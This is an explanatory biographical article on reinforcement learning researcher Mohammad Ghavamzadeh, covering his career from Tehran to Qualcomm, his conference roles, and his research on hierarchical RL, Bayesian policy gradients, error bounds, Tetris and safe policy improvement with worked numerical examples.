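# Mohammad Ghavamzadeh: career and research in reinforcement learning

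## Career, professional roles and present position

Mohammad Ghavamzadeh is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximize its total reward. He earned his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2005, then spent eight years in public research at a Canadian university and a French state institute. Since 2013 he has worked in research labs at Adobe, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, Amazon and Qualcomm.

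Ghavamzadeh first worked at non-commercial institutions, where he studied how much data a learner needs and what can go wrong when it acts. He then took the same questions to companies that wanted to place advertisements, recommend products and fine-tune language models, and he kept publishing. In late November 2025, the computer science bibliography dblp listed 111 conference papers, 20 journal items, two book chapters and 93 preprints under his name, though many of the preprints are early versions of the published papers.

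### The basic concepts

Nearly all of this work is based on the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of RL. An MDP consists of states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action.

A factory machine is either in good order or worn, and each morning the operator runs it or repairs it. Running a good machine earns 10 that day, with a one in five chance that the machine is worn the next morning. Running a worn machine earns 4, and the machine stays worn. A repair costs 5, takes the whole day and leaves the machine in good order. This is a complete MDP with two states and two actions.

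A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Always run" is a policy, and so is "run when good, repair when worn". The return is the total reward of one run of the process, usually with later rewards discounted. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. (A second version takes both a state and a first action.) With γ = 0.9, a worn machine under "always run" has the value 4 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 4 + …, which comes to 40. Under the policy that repairs worn machines, the two values have to satisfy

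V(good) = 10 + 0.9 × [0.8 V(good) + 0.2 V(worn)]

V(worn) = −5 + 0.9 V(good)

and the solution is about 77 for a good machine and 64 for a worn one. An operator who will not lose a day and 5 units on a repair therefore gives up about 24 in the long run.

Unlike this operator, who knows every number in the problem, an RL learner has to estimate what matters from experience, often with far too many states for a table of values. One family of methods adjusts the policy directly. Suppose the operator repairs a worn machine with probability p. Increasing p from 0 to 0.1 raises the value of a worn machine from 40 to about 48, so repairing more often improves the policy. The policy gradient extends this idea to a policy with many adjustable parameters. It gives the direction in which to change them to raise the expected return.

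If the machine's condition did not change, the problem would be a bandit, in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards. For example, an operator may be able to buy oil from three suppliers but find out how good each oil is only by using it. Using a poor oil for a day costs money, but an operator who uses the current favourite that day learns nothing about the other two.

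### From Tehran to Amazon

On his homepage, Ghavamzadeh lists his positions up to Amazon, with titles and dates. Under *Awards & Honors*, he also lists his two Tehran degrees and his class ranks. The last row of the table is based on papers from 2026.

| Years | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 1994 | University of Tehran | B.S. with honours, second of 60 students |
| Fall 1997 | University of Tehran | M.S. with honours, first of 30 students |
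| 2001–2005 | University of Massachusetts Amherst | PhD in computer science, under Sridhar Mahadevan |
| 2005–2008 | University of Alberta | Postdoctoral fellow |
| 2008–2013 | INRIA Lille, SequeL team | Chargé de recherche |
| 2013–2017 | Adobe Research | Senior Analytics Researcher |
| June 2014 | Université Lille 1 | Habilitation à diriger des recherches |
| 2017–2018 | DeepMind | Staff Research Scientist |
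| 2018–2020 | Facebook AI Research | Senior Research Scientist |
| 2020–2023 | Google Research | Senior Staff Research Scientist |
| From 2023 | Amazon AGI | Senior Principal Scientist |
| By February 2026 | Qualcomm AI Research | Title not known |

Ghavamzadeh finished his master's degree in 1997 and started at Amherst in 2001, and he probably spent part of the time between at Michigan State University. He lists a best poster award from a student contest there in spring 2001, followed by a fellowship nomination at Amherst that fall. He was already working with Mahadevan by then, since dblp lists two joint papers from 2001, one of which appeared at the Autonomous Agents conference in Montreal that spring. He most likely began his doctoral work at Michigan State and moved to Amherst in the summer, but this is an inference from the award and the joint papers, and his homepage lists no Michigan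 State degree or post.

His doctoral research concerned hierarchical RL, in which a learner divides a task into subtasks. According to his VideoLectures speaker profile, his postdoctoral fellowship began in September 2005. From Alberta he went to INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, as a chargé de recherche, a permanent research post. He stayed five years, longer than in any job since. In June 2014, when he had already left for Adobe, he defended his habilitation, a French qualification above the doctorate for supervising research students. His student Victor Gabillon completed a doctorate the same month, and the French Association for Artificial Intelligence later ranked Gabillon's thesis second in the country.

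In industry, Ghavamzadeh stayed in jobs for less time and, for a long time, published more papers. By his own count, he published eleven conference papers in 2020, twelve in 2022 and ten in 2023. Much of his research at Adobe, DeepMind and Facebook dealt with safety, meaning limits on how badly a learned policy may perform. At Amazon he became science lead for RL from human feedback on the company's Nova models. He counts six conference papers for 2024, his first full year there. This drop is weak evidence that the move reduced his output, because it covers only one year and papers appear a year or so after the work.

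### The move to Qualcomm

Ghavamzadeh's homepage still listed Amazon AGI as his employer on 30 December 2025, but he had evidently not updated it since the first half of that year. In the same version, he writes that he "will serve" in the review of papers for two conferences that took place in July and August 2025. The page therefore does not establish where he worked in the autumn.

The 2026 papers are better evidence, although they conflict. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, February 2026) lists him at Qualcomm AI Research, with a Qualcomm e-mail address. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), dated 3 February, also lists him at Qualcomm, but *DISPO* (Karaman, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), dated the same day, lists him at Amazon AGI.

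Ghavamzadeh is much more likely to have been at Qualcomm than at Amazon in February. Researchers often list the employer for whom they did the work, even if they have left by the time the paper comes out. That would explain the Amazon affiliation on *DISPO*, whose lead author did the work as an intern at Amazon AGI and whose other authors all have Amazon affiliations. A mistaken Qualcomm affiliation would be hard to explain, because Ruida Zhou of Amazon is a co-author of both papers of 3 February, and nobody in that group had a reason to list a current Amazon colleague at Qualcomm.

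*MAPLE* (Yasarla, Hegde and colleagues, May 2026), which presents a method for training self-driving systems, removes most of the remaining doubt. All twelve authors work for Qualcomm. Ten of them, including Ghavamzadeh, are at Qualcomm AI Research, an initiative of Qualcomm Technologies, Inc., according to a footnote. One of the ten, Fatih Porikli, wrote a survey of video captioning with Ghavamzadeh in 2023.

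Ghavamzadeh therefore moved to Qualcomm between the first half of 2025 and early February 2026. None of the three Qualcomm papers gives his job title or the date he joined. *MAPLE* is the latest dated evidence of where he works. It is reasonable to assume, but not confirmed, that he is still at Qualcomm in December 2026.

### Editorial and conference work

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where volunteers select the papers. An area chair oversees the reviews of a batch of submissions and recommends which to accept, and a senior area chair supervises several area chairs. The table combines the roles Ghavamzadeh reports in *Professional Activities* with the 2025 roles on his homepage. He announced his 2025 ICML and RLC roles in advance.

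| Conference | Area chair or senior programme committee | Senior area chair |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) | 2013, 2014, 2017–2019, 2023, 2024 | 2020–2022 |
| ICML (International Conference on Machine Learning) | 2018–2022 | 2023–2025 |
| ICLR (International Conference on Learning Representations) | 2021–2025 | – |
| AAAI (Conference on Artificial Intelligence) | 2017, 2018 | 2023, 2024 |
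| IJCAI (International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence) | 2011, 2015, 2016, 2018 | – |
| AISTATS (Artificial Intelligence and Statistics) | 2020 | – |
| ECML (European Conference on Machine Learning) | 2016 | – |
| RLC (Reinforcement Learning Conference) | 2025 | – |

Ghavamzadeh sat on the steering committee of the European Workshop on Reinforcement Learning from 2011 to 2016 and has reviewed grant proposals for the French and Canadian research agencies.

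Between 2004 and 2024, Ghavamzadeh co-chaired ten workshops and four tutorials on subjects that follow his research fairly closely. In 2008, while moving from Alberta to INRIA, he helped run a NeurIPS workshop on model uncertainty and risk in RL, so his interest in risk predates his first corporate job. While at Adobe, he co-chaired workshops on customer lifetime value (ICML 2014) and machine learning in e-commerce (NeurIPS 2015). In 2019 he co-chaired "Safety and Robustness in Decision-making" at NeurIPS with Shie Mannor, Yisong Yue, Marek Petrik and Yinlam Chow. In 2023, the year he moved from Google to Amazon, he co-chaired "The Many Facets of Preference-Based Learning" at ICML with Viktor Bengs, Robert Busa-Fekete, Branislav Kveton and Aadirupa Saha. The most recent event he lists, at the first Reinforcement Learning Conference in 2024, was about moving RL from research into practice.

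It is unclear whether he currently holds a standing editorship. He served on the editorial board of the *Machine Learning Journal* from 2011 to 2020 and was a guest editor of its special issue on safe and fair machine learning from 2021 to 2023. In March 2026, the *Editorial Board* page of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* still listed him as an action editor, a role that involves handling individual submissions. But the page gives his employer as Google Research, which he left in 2023, and he does not include the role in his own list. The page is therefore good evidence that he became an action editor, but not that he still is one.

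### Awards and collaborators

His main awards are best student paper prizes at Autonomous Agents in 2001 and at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2015, a best paper award at an ICML workshop on real-life RL in 2019, and the journal *Information Fusion*'s best survey award in 2022. INRIA gave him its award for scientific excellence in 2011.

Some of Ghavamzadeh's collaborations have continued through several changes of employer. The counts below cover conference papers, journal articles and book chapters listed in dblp up to November 2025. They exclude preprints and count a conference paper and its later journal version separately. His most frequent co-author is Alessandro Lazaric, with 23 joint publications between 2010 and 2020, 16 of them from 2010 to 2012, when Ghavamzadeh was at INRIA. Yinlam Chow follows with 20 from 2014 to 2024, beginning in Ghavamzadeh's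 Adobe years and continuing through his next three jobs. Branislav Kveton has 13 (2016–2023), Shie Mannor 12 (2008–2022, excluding a 2005 workshop report with 27 authors), Csaba Szepesvári 11 (2008–2023), Marek Petrik nine (2015–2025) and Craig Boutilier eight (2019–2024). Mahadevan, his doctoral supervisor, has 11, eight of them from 2001 to 2007. After an eight-year gap, the two published together again, with Petrik among their co-authors, and the first of these later papers won the 2015 prize.

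## Hierarchy, uncertainty and error bounds: Amherst, Alberta and INRIA

Until 2013, most of Ghavamzadeh's research dealt with the practical problem that RL needs too much experience. At Amherst he broke large tasks into smaller ones, and at Alberta he tried to get more information out of each run. At INRIA he studied how much error remains after a given amount of data.

His usual test case at Amherst was a simulated factory in which driverless vehicles carry parts from a warehouse to four machines and bring the finished assemblies back. Ghavamzadeh, Mahadevan and Makar (2003), in *Extending Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning to Continuous-Time, Average-Reward, and Multi-Agent Models*, count 100 locations for a vehicle, nine possible loads (including none), eight buffers that each hold up to three parts, and four kinds of part that the warehouse may or may not have in stock. That makes 100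 × 9 × 4⁸ × 2⁴ states, or about 940 million, which is too many for any learner to try every action in each one.

### Subtasks that take time

In hierarchical RL, the program learns each subtask and then calls it like a single action. In the factory, the whole job calls subtasks such as "deliver material to machine 1" or "bring back the assembly from machine 3". These in turn call "drive to the loading deck" or "load", and so on down to single moves. The program can ignore most of the factory when learning each subtask. Driving depends only on the vehicle's location, so 100 states are enough, and delivering material to a given machine needs about 7,200.

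An ordinary MDP can't represent such calls, because each of its actions takes exactly one step. Driving to a machine may take two steps or twenty, and with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 at the end is worth 8.1 after two steps and 1.2 after twenty. The next action can also depend on memory of what has happened since the subtask began. If a robot has to sweep a room twice and then leave, an observer who sees it near the door can't tell whether it is about to leave or start the second sweep.

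A semi-Markov decision process deals with both problems by describing the system only at the moments when one subtask ends and the learner chooses the next. It replaces the usual transition probabilities with P(s′, N | s, a), the probability that subtask a, called in state s, ends in state s′ after N steps. If the policy calls a in state s, the value of s is

V(s) = r(s, a) + Σ γᴺ P(s′, N | s, a) V(s′)

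where r(s, a) is the expected reward during the subtask and the sum covers every possible end state and duration.

Ghavamzadeh built on MAXQ, a method that Thomas Dietterich published in 2000. MAXQ splits the value of calling subtask a within a parent task i into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the reward the learner expects inside the subtask, and C(i, s, a) is the value of completing the parent task afterwards. In a delivery task without discounting, for example, if fetching the part earns −3 and finishing the delivery then earns 10, the value of calling "fetch" is −3 + 10 = 7. The −3 splits in the same way, perhaps into −2 for the drive to the shelf and −1 for picking up the part. The drive earns the same reward whichever delivery requires it, so the program can learn that value once and use it in every parent task.

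This sum leaves out rewards received after the parent task ends, which can lead to a worse policy. In a draft of his thesis, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Multi-Agent Environments*, Ghavamzadeh tested four algorithms on a small factory with 78 states. The vehicle received a reward of 20 for delivering a part from machine 1, 1 for delivering a part from machine 2, and −1 for every other action. The best policy always serves machine 1, and two algorithms that also counted the reward after the end of a subtask found it. MAXQ and the fourth algorithm alternated between the machines, because the value they gave to "go to machine" included the penalty for the trip but not the reward for the later delivery.

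The thesis calls the first outcome hierarchically optimal, meaning that it is the best overall policy the hierarchy allows. The second is only recursively optimal, meaning that each subtask's policy is the best possible given the subtasks below it. But recursive optimality makes subtasks easier to reuse, because each one is solved without regard to its surroundings.

### Continuous time, average reward and several vehicles

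Earlier hierarchical methods assumed discrete time steps and discounted rewards. In *Continuous-Time Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan (2001) dropped the assumption of discrete time steps. A subtask can last any length of time t, the discount becomes e^(−βt), and rewards can accumulate at a steady rate as well as arrive in lump sums.

Discounting is awkward for a factory that never closes, where the natural goal is the highest average reward per unit of time. Under that criterion, the learner values each subtask by its reward minus the average reward for the time it takes. If a vehicle averages a reward of 2 per minute, a ten-minute delivery that yields 15 is 5 worse than average. The 2003 algorithms kept a separate average for each subtask, while the thesis version keeps one for the whole job, which allows it to aim for hierarchical optimality. On a larger factory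 problem with one vehicle, the average-reward algorithm beat its discounted counterpart in discrete time but only matched it in continuous time.

Several vehicles make the problem much larger, because the best choice for one depends on what the others are doing. In Ghavamzadeh's approach, all vehicles have the same hierarchy but take account of each other only near the top. For a vehicle that is choosing its next job, the value of delivering to machine 1 while a second vehicle collects from machine 3 is

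V(deliver to 1) + C(whole job; deliver to 1, collect from 3)

Only the second term depends on the other vehicle. This is an approximation, and it would be poor in a factory where vehicles often blocked each other. It spares a vehicle from learning how to respond to another's individual moves, such as a left turn, and the vehicles only need to exchange information about their current subtasks. The thesis also covers the case in which communication has a cost and the vehicles learn when to communicate. In a simulated taxi problem, as that cost rose, their performance moved towards that of taxis that ignored each other.

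### The factory experiment

In the 2003 report, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues tested this approach with four vehicles. Parts arrived about every four seconds, and the machines took 15 to 30 seconds on average to assemble them. They measured throughput, the number of finished assemblies that reached the warehouse per unit of time. They ran each experiment five times and averaged the results.

They compared four cooperating vehicles with four "selfish" ones that used the same hierarchy but learned independently, with a single hierarchical learner, and with three common factory rules: first come first served, longest queue first and nearest station first. They also ran Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for every state and action, without a hierarchy. After 70,000 simulated seconds, its throughput was 0.07, against 2.6 for the single hierarchical learner.

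The cooperating vehicles ended with higher throughput than the selfish ones and all three factory rules, though the report gives these results only as curves. The selfish vehicles learned slightly faster at first, but then their throughput began to fluctuate because several would choose the same job and all but the first had to wait. Coordinating at the top two levels slowed learning and brought no improvement, since the second level mostly concerned driving, which these vehicles did not need to coordinate.

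The large gap between 0.07 and 2.6 is weaker evidence for the algorithm than it seems, because the hierarchical learner started with a person's knowledge of which jobs matter and which facts each job can ignore, while the flat learner had to fill in an enormous table from scratch. A flat learner with a compact approximation of the value function would have been a stronger baseline. The comparison between cooperating and selfish vehicles is fairer, because both had the same hierarchy.

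That prior knowledge is also the main weakness of the method. A person has to supply the hierarchy, and the program can only find the best policy within it. If the best policy overall mixes two jobs in a way the hierarchy rules out, the program cannot find it, however much experience it gets. Ghavamzadeh acknowledges this but argues that flat methods are impractical at this scale, so the best policy consistent with a sensible hierarchy is the next best target. He also cites Herbert Simon's argument that many complex systems consist of parts that interact only weakly. This defence is persuasive for a factory, where an engineer can easily list the jobs. It is much weaker for less familiar problems, because the thesis offers no way to estimate how much worse a bad hierarchy makes the policy. The thesis draft and the 2003 report also do not prove that the new average-reward algorithms converge.

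### Policy gradients with a measure of uncertainty

Tables of values also fail when quantities such as position and speed vary continuously. In *Hierarchical Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan therefore added policy gradients to the hierarchy. The thesis combines the two approaches in a ship-steering task, using value functions for the few high-level choices and policy gradients for the steering. But noise makes policy gradients slow to learn, and at Alberta Ghavamzadeh and Yaakov Engel set out to reduce that noise.

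A learner normally estimates the gradient by running its policy M times and averaging. Write ξ for one run, R(ξ) for its return and u(ξ) for its score, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make that run more likely. The usual estimate, known as Monte Carlo, is

gradient ≈ (1/M) × [R(ξ₁)u(ξ₁) + … + R(ξ_M)u(ξ_M)]

This estimate is correct on average but can be far off in any one case. *Bayesian Policy Gradient and Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Ghavamzadeh, Engel and Valko, 2016) gives a simple example in which the policy draws a number a from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward is a itself. Raising the mean raises the expected reward by the same amount, so the true gradient with respect to the mean is 1. The score of a draw is also a, so each draw contributes a² to the average, which is 0.01 for a draw of 0.1 and 4 for a draw of 2.

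A plot of those two draws against their rewards would suggest that the reward is a linear function of the number drawn. The learner could calculate the gradient from that line and the probability of drawing each number, which its policy already specifies, but Monte Carlo uses neither.

Bayesian quadrature, which the statistician Anthony O'Hagan proposed in 1991, does use them. It represents the unknown function as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, in which a formula called the kernel determines how strongly the values at two points are related. Each observation narrows the distribution. Since the gradient is an integral involving the unknown function, it gets a distribution too, with a mean that serves as the estimate and a covariance that measures its uncertainty. In the simpler of the paper's two models, these are

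estimate = U (K + Σ)⁻¹ y

covariance = G − U (K + Σ)⁻¹ Uᵀ

Here y lists the M returns, the columns of U are the scores of the M runs, and Σ describes the noise in the returns. G is the Fisher information matrix, the average of u(ξ)u(ξ)ᵀ over all runs the policy might produce. The entry of K for runs ξ and ξ′ is the kernel value u(ξ)ᵀG⁻¹u(ξ′). Before the first run the covariance is G, and the second term subtracts the uncertainty that the data have removed.

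In the one-number example, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues repeated both estimates 10,000 times. With ten draws, the Monte Carlo estimates averaged 0.995 with a standard deviation of 0.438, and the Bayesian estimates averaged 0.986 with a standard deviation of 0.050. With 100 draws, the standard deviations fell to 0.140 for Monte Carlo and 0.000001 for the Bayesian method. The Bayesian figure is so small largely because the example's reward is smooth and has no noise, which is about the easiest case for a Gaussian process to fit.

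A control problem with runs of 20 steps is a better test. With 10, 20 or 40 runs per update, the Bayesian method learned better policies than Monte Carlo. With five, it did worse, because an estimate based on so little data depends heavily on the prior assumptions. A variant that made smaller updates when the covariance was large beat Monte Carlo even with five runs, which is good evidence that the measure of uncertainty is useful in itself.

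The method needs a policy that changes smoothly with its parameters, and the formulas assume that the returns follow a Gaussian process with normally distributed noise. The authors chose the kernel because it lets them solve the integrals exactly, and they concede that the resulting loss of accuracy "is hard to quantify". The learner also needs G, which it must estimate in practice. In the control problem, the Bayesian method still beat Monte Carlo when it used an estimated G.

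In 2006, Ghavamzadeh and Engel's *Bayesian Policy Gradient Algorithms* introduced a method that treats each run as a single observation. The method does not need the Markov property, so it suits problems in which the learner sees only part of the state, but it uses data inefficiently when the property holds. A year later, their *Bayesian Actor-Critic Algorithms* put the Gaussian process on the value of each state and action instead. This second method learns from single transitions, using the fact that a reward should equal the value of the current state and action minus the discounted value of the next, plus noise.

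### Error bounds for a limited amount of data

The Monte Carlo gradient converges to the true gradient as the number of trials, M, grows without limit, but this doesn't bound the error at M = 100. Many proofs in RL similarly show that an algorithm eventually converges, which is little help to someone who can run only a fixed number of trials.

A finite-sample bound instead limits the error after n samples to a given amount, with probability at least 1 − δ. For the average of n independent rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)). With 1,000 rewards, the average is within about 0.043 of the true mean with probability at least 95%. Halving this bound takes four times as many rewards.

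Such bounds are harder to prove for RL because errors in one round affect the next. At INRIA, Ghavamzadeh worked on this problem with Alessandro Lazaric and Rémi Munos. Among other methods, they studied classification-based policy iteration, which improves a policy without approximating its value function. The journal version, *Analysis of Classification-based Policy Iteration Algorithms*, dates from 2016, according to Ghavamzadeh's list *Publications By Year*.

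In each round of the algorithm, the learner picks N states and tries every action in each of them, following the current policy for the rest of H steps. It repeats this M times and averages the returns. Then it trains a classifier, a program that assigns a label to each input, to choose an action in every state. The training weights each mistake by the return it loses. If two actions have returns of 10 and 9.9, choosing the worse one has a weight of 0.1, and if they have returns of 10 and 2, the weight is 8. The learner needs a simulator that it can restart from any chosen state.

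For problems with two actions, the three authors proved a bound on the average loss of the new policy in one round. Leaving out constants and the dependence on δ, it is

loss ≤ best loss in the class + √(h log N / N) + √(h log(MN) / MN) + γᴴ

The class is the set of policies that the classifier can represent, and h, its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible it is. More data shrinks the two middle terms but not the first. A more flexible classifier may reduce the first term, but it also increases h. Repeating the trials in the same states has limited value because M does not appear in the second term, so a learner with a fixed budget usually does better by visiting more states.

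The errors add up over many rounds. The bound on the final policy multiplies the loss per round by 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99. Another factor grows when the sampled states differ from those that good policies visit, and in most applications nobody knows how large it is. The bound is therefore a poor guide to the actual error in a given problem, and is more useful for deciding where to use additional samples.

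### Tetris

Tetris was an embarrassing benchmark for RL because methods that learned a value function played badly, while the best players came from the cross-entropy method, which ignores the sequential structure of the game. This method draws many sets of parameters at random, plays games with each, keeps the best sets, draws new ones near them and repeats.

Victor Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Bruno Scherrer suspected that good Tetris policies are simpler to represent than their value functions, in which case a method that searches for policies directly should do better. In *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris* (2013), they tested this with an extension of the classification-based algorithm. The extension cuts each trial short and uses a learned value function to estimate the rest of the return. Shorter trials take less computation and give less noisy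 estimates, but the estimates depend more on the accuracy of the value function.

On a small 10 × 10 board, the new algorithm outperformed the cross-entropy method. On the 10 × 20 board the two reached similar scores, but the new algorithm needed only about a sixth as many samples (calls to the game simulator). Its best player cleared 51 million lines per game on average, compared with roughly 35 million for the best earlier player, which Christophe Thiery and Scherrer had found with the cross-entropy method. The saving in samples is the stronger result, because the 51 million is the score of one selected player and is a poor guide to what a typical run achieves. Both methods relied on features of the board that people had designed, such as the number of holes, rather than learning the game from the raw squares.

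## Safety in sequential decisions: Adobe, DeepMind and Facebook

Ghavamzadeh joined Adobe in 2013. A bad policy there could show the wrong advertisements to real customers, whereas a bad Tetris policy only loses a simulated game. For the next seven years, much of his research was about limiting the damage a bad policy could do.

"Safety" has three meanings in this work. Most often, it means that a new policy does no worse than the one already in use, called the baseline. It can also mean avoiding rare but very bad outcomes, even if the average result is worse, or keeping a separate quantity, such as the number of times a robot collides with something, below a fixed limit. Yinlam Chow divided the joint work with Ghavamzadeh in the same way in a set of slides from about 2018, *Safety in Sequential Decision Making*.

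Ghavamzadeh's own definition seems to have been narrower. In an undated seminar abstract from UC San Diego, almost certainly his because it covers the same series of projects, the speaker calls a policy safe if it "is guaranteed to perform at least as well as a baseline". His reason is that such a guarantee helps to convince the managers of a product, a hospital or an investment fund that the policy will not harm their business. According to the *Teaching Experience* page on his website, he taught "Safety in Reinforcement Learning" at a Toronto summer school in 2018 and lectured at Stanford that autumn on safe and risk-sensitive decisions. His homepage lists no talk or paper on wider AI risk or governance.

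### Testing a new policy on old data

A company may not want to try an untested policy on its customers, but it has records of what the current policy did. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that uses such records to decide whether to release a new policy. The user chooses a minimum performance, such as that of the current policy, and an error probability δ, such as 5%. The probability that the algorithm releases a policy that falls short of this minimum is at most δ.

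It first reweights the old data. For every recorded run, it multiplies the return by

w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_old(a_T|s_T)]

where π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s. Suppose the old policy shows advertisements A and B equally often, and the new one would show A 80% of the time. A recorded visit with A then counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times, and a visit with B counts 0.4 times. The average of the weighted returns is a correct estimate on average, provided the old policy sometimes takes every action the new one might take.

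The next step is a lower confidence bound. Thomas and colleagues scale all returns to lie between 0 and 1, but the weights can push some of them far above 1. They therefore cap each weighted return at a number c. Capping can only lower the average, so it cannot make a lower bound too optimistic. With n runs, the bound is

bound = m − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where m and s² are the mean and variance of the capped values. With δ = 5% and c = 10, the last term alone subtracts 0.87 at 100 runs and 0.09 at 1,000. A small dataset will therefore rarely justify a new policy, however good the policy is.

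Finally, the algorithm compares the bound with the minimum. If it tested many policies on the same data, some would pass by luck, and testing even two can double the error rate. It therefore uses a fifth of the runs to find one candidate and the rest to test it. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns no policy and the company keeps the old one.

The three authors also tried two approximate bounds, Student's t-test and the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much an average varies. These bounds need fewer runs, but their error rate can exceed δ, so they call the resulting algorithms "semi-safe".

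One of their experiments used Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The algorithm needed 900 runs to find an improvement with the strict bound, but only 400 when it used cross-validation to decide how far the new policy could depart from the old one. A version that repeats the whole procedure as new data arrive needed as few as 50 runs when it used the bootstrap. In Mountain Car, this repeated version wrongly declared a policy safe less than 0.6% of the time, against the 5% allowed. It made no such errors in a small grid world or in a marketing problem based on data from a Fortune 20 company. These low error rates are reassuring, but they also suggest that the tests were stricter than the user had asked for and rejected some policies that were good enough.

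The guarantee is weaker for the repeated version because the 5% applies to each round. The 2015 paper wrongly gave 2δ as the limit on the chance of at least one bad release over any number of rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected the limit to kδ for k rounds. At δ = 5%, this limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and so guarantees nothing. The version in the experiments also reuses test data from earlier rounds, so even with the strict bound, its formal guarantee lasts only until the first change of policy. Ghavamzadeh and his coauthors expected the resulting error to be small compared with the bound's conservatism, and the low error rates support this expectation.

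Long tasks are a more serious problem, because the weights multiply at every step. In the advertising example, a customer who sees A on all ten visits has a weight of about 110, and one who sees B every time has a weight of about 0.0001. A few runs then dominate the average, and the bound is useless without a great deal of data. Romain Laroche, Paul Trichelair and Remi Tachet des Combes criticized the approach for this reason in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), but noted that it needs no model of the MDP. Thomas and colleagues themselves named the need for more data as a main drawback, and warned that the guarantee is only approximate if customers' behaviour changes over time.

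Marek Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow used a model instead in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016). Their method picks the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the baseline across all models that fit the data within a margin of error. The baseline has zero advantage over itself, so the chosen policy's worst-case advantage is never negative. But the method can be too cautious. In an example from the paper, it may keep a baseline with a return of 1 although another policy would return 1 + 2ε.

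### Exploring within a budget

A learner that collects its own data has to try policies it knows little about, and some of them will be bad. At Facebook, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, limited the total loss by requiring that the learner's total reward so far always be at least a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline policy would have earned.

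If the baseline earns 100 a day and α is 10%, a learner that follows it for nine days earns 900, which is 90% of what the baseline would earn in ten. It can therefore use the tenth day for an experiment that might earn nothing.

No learner can guarantee the rule for actual rewards, because even the best policy can have a run of bad luck. The authors therefore apply it to expected rewards, comparing the expected total of the policies the learner has played with that of the baseline. They prove that, with high probability, the learner satisfies this version throughout.

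Earlier work had applied the same idea to bandits, where an experiment has no lasting effects, but an experiment in an MDP may affect later rewards. If an experiment leaves the factory machine from the first section worn, the operator cannot immediately earn the usual amount by returning to the old policy, because following it now means paying for a repair. The learner must therefore take into account the state an experiment may leave it in.

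The algorithm, CUCRL2, keeps a range of plausible values for every reward and transition probability. It first finds the policy that would earn the most reward under the most favourable values, which leads it to explore. Then it evaluates this policy under the least favourable values. If the total reward would still satisfy the rule, it plays the policy for a while. Otherwise it plays the baseline. It uses data from both kinds of period to improve its estimates.

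Garcelon and colleagues tested this on a simulated shop that orders stock each month and can store six items. The baseline's average reward was 0.565, compared with 0.603 for the best policy. Over 100 runs, CUCRL2 never broke the rule in the first 15,000 steps, while the same algorithm without the rule often did, especially when α was small. But CUCRL2 learned more slowly, because it had to follow the baseline until it had built up a margin. The version in the experiment also re-evaluated past policies with newer data, which improves the estimates but isn't covered by the proof of how fast the algorithm learns.

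According to that proof, the total shortfall from the best policy after T steps grows in proportion to √T, as it does without the rule. But the proof assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state. This rules out irreversible accidents, which are often the main reason to want a safe learner. The paper leaves open whether conservative exploration in continuing tasks requires this assumption.

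They also asked whether a learner without a model of the MDP could follow the rule. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) gave the first bound on the shortfall for such a learner. The bound relies on a truncated form of the reweighting that Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh used in 2015.

Ghavamzadeh also continued the work on bandits. His 2017 paper with Abbas Kazerouni, Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and Benjamin Van Roy assumed that an option's average reward is a linear function of known features, such as a customer's age and past purchases. *Conservative Contextual Bandits: Beyond Linear Representations* (2025), which he lists on his homepage, drops that assumption. This matters for advertising, where there is little reason to expect the reward to depend linearly on a customer's features.

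### Rare bad outcomes

A policy can beat the baseline on average and still be unacceptable. Suppose one policy has a loss of 1 in 95% of runs and 40 in the other 5%, while another always has a loss of 4. Their average losses are 2.95 and 4, so an ordinary RL learner picks the first policy, even though its average loss in the worst 5% of runs is 40, compared with 4 for the second.

This average over a chosen worst fraction is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a cost Z and a worst fraction q, it is

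CVaR = min over ν of { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / q }

For the risky policy and q = 5%, setting ν = 1 gives 1 + (0.05 × 39)/0.05 = 40, and no other ν gives less.

Plain value at risk is an older measure. At the 95% level, it is the smallest cost that at least 95% of runs do not exceed, which is 1 for the risky policy and 4 for the steady one. The risky policy ranks as safer because the measure does not reflect how bad the worst 5% of runs are. It is more useful when failure has no degrees, as when a robot either hits an obstacle or does not.

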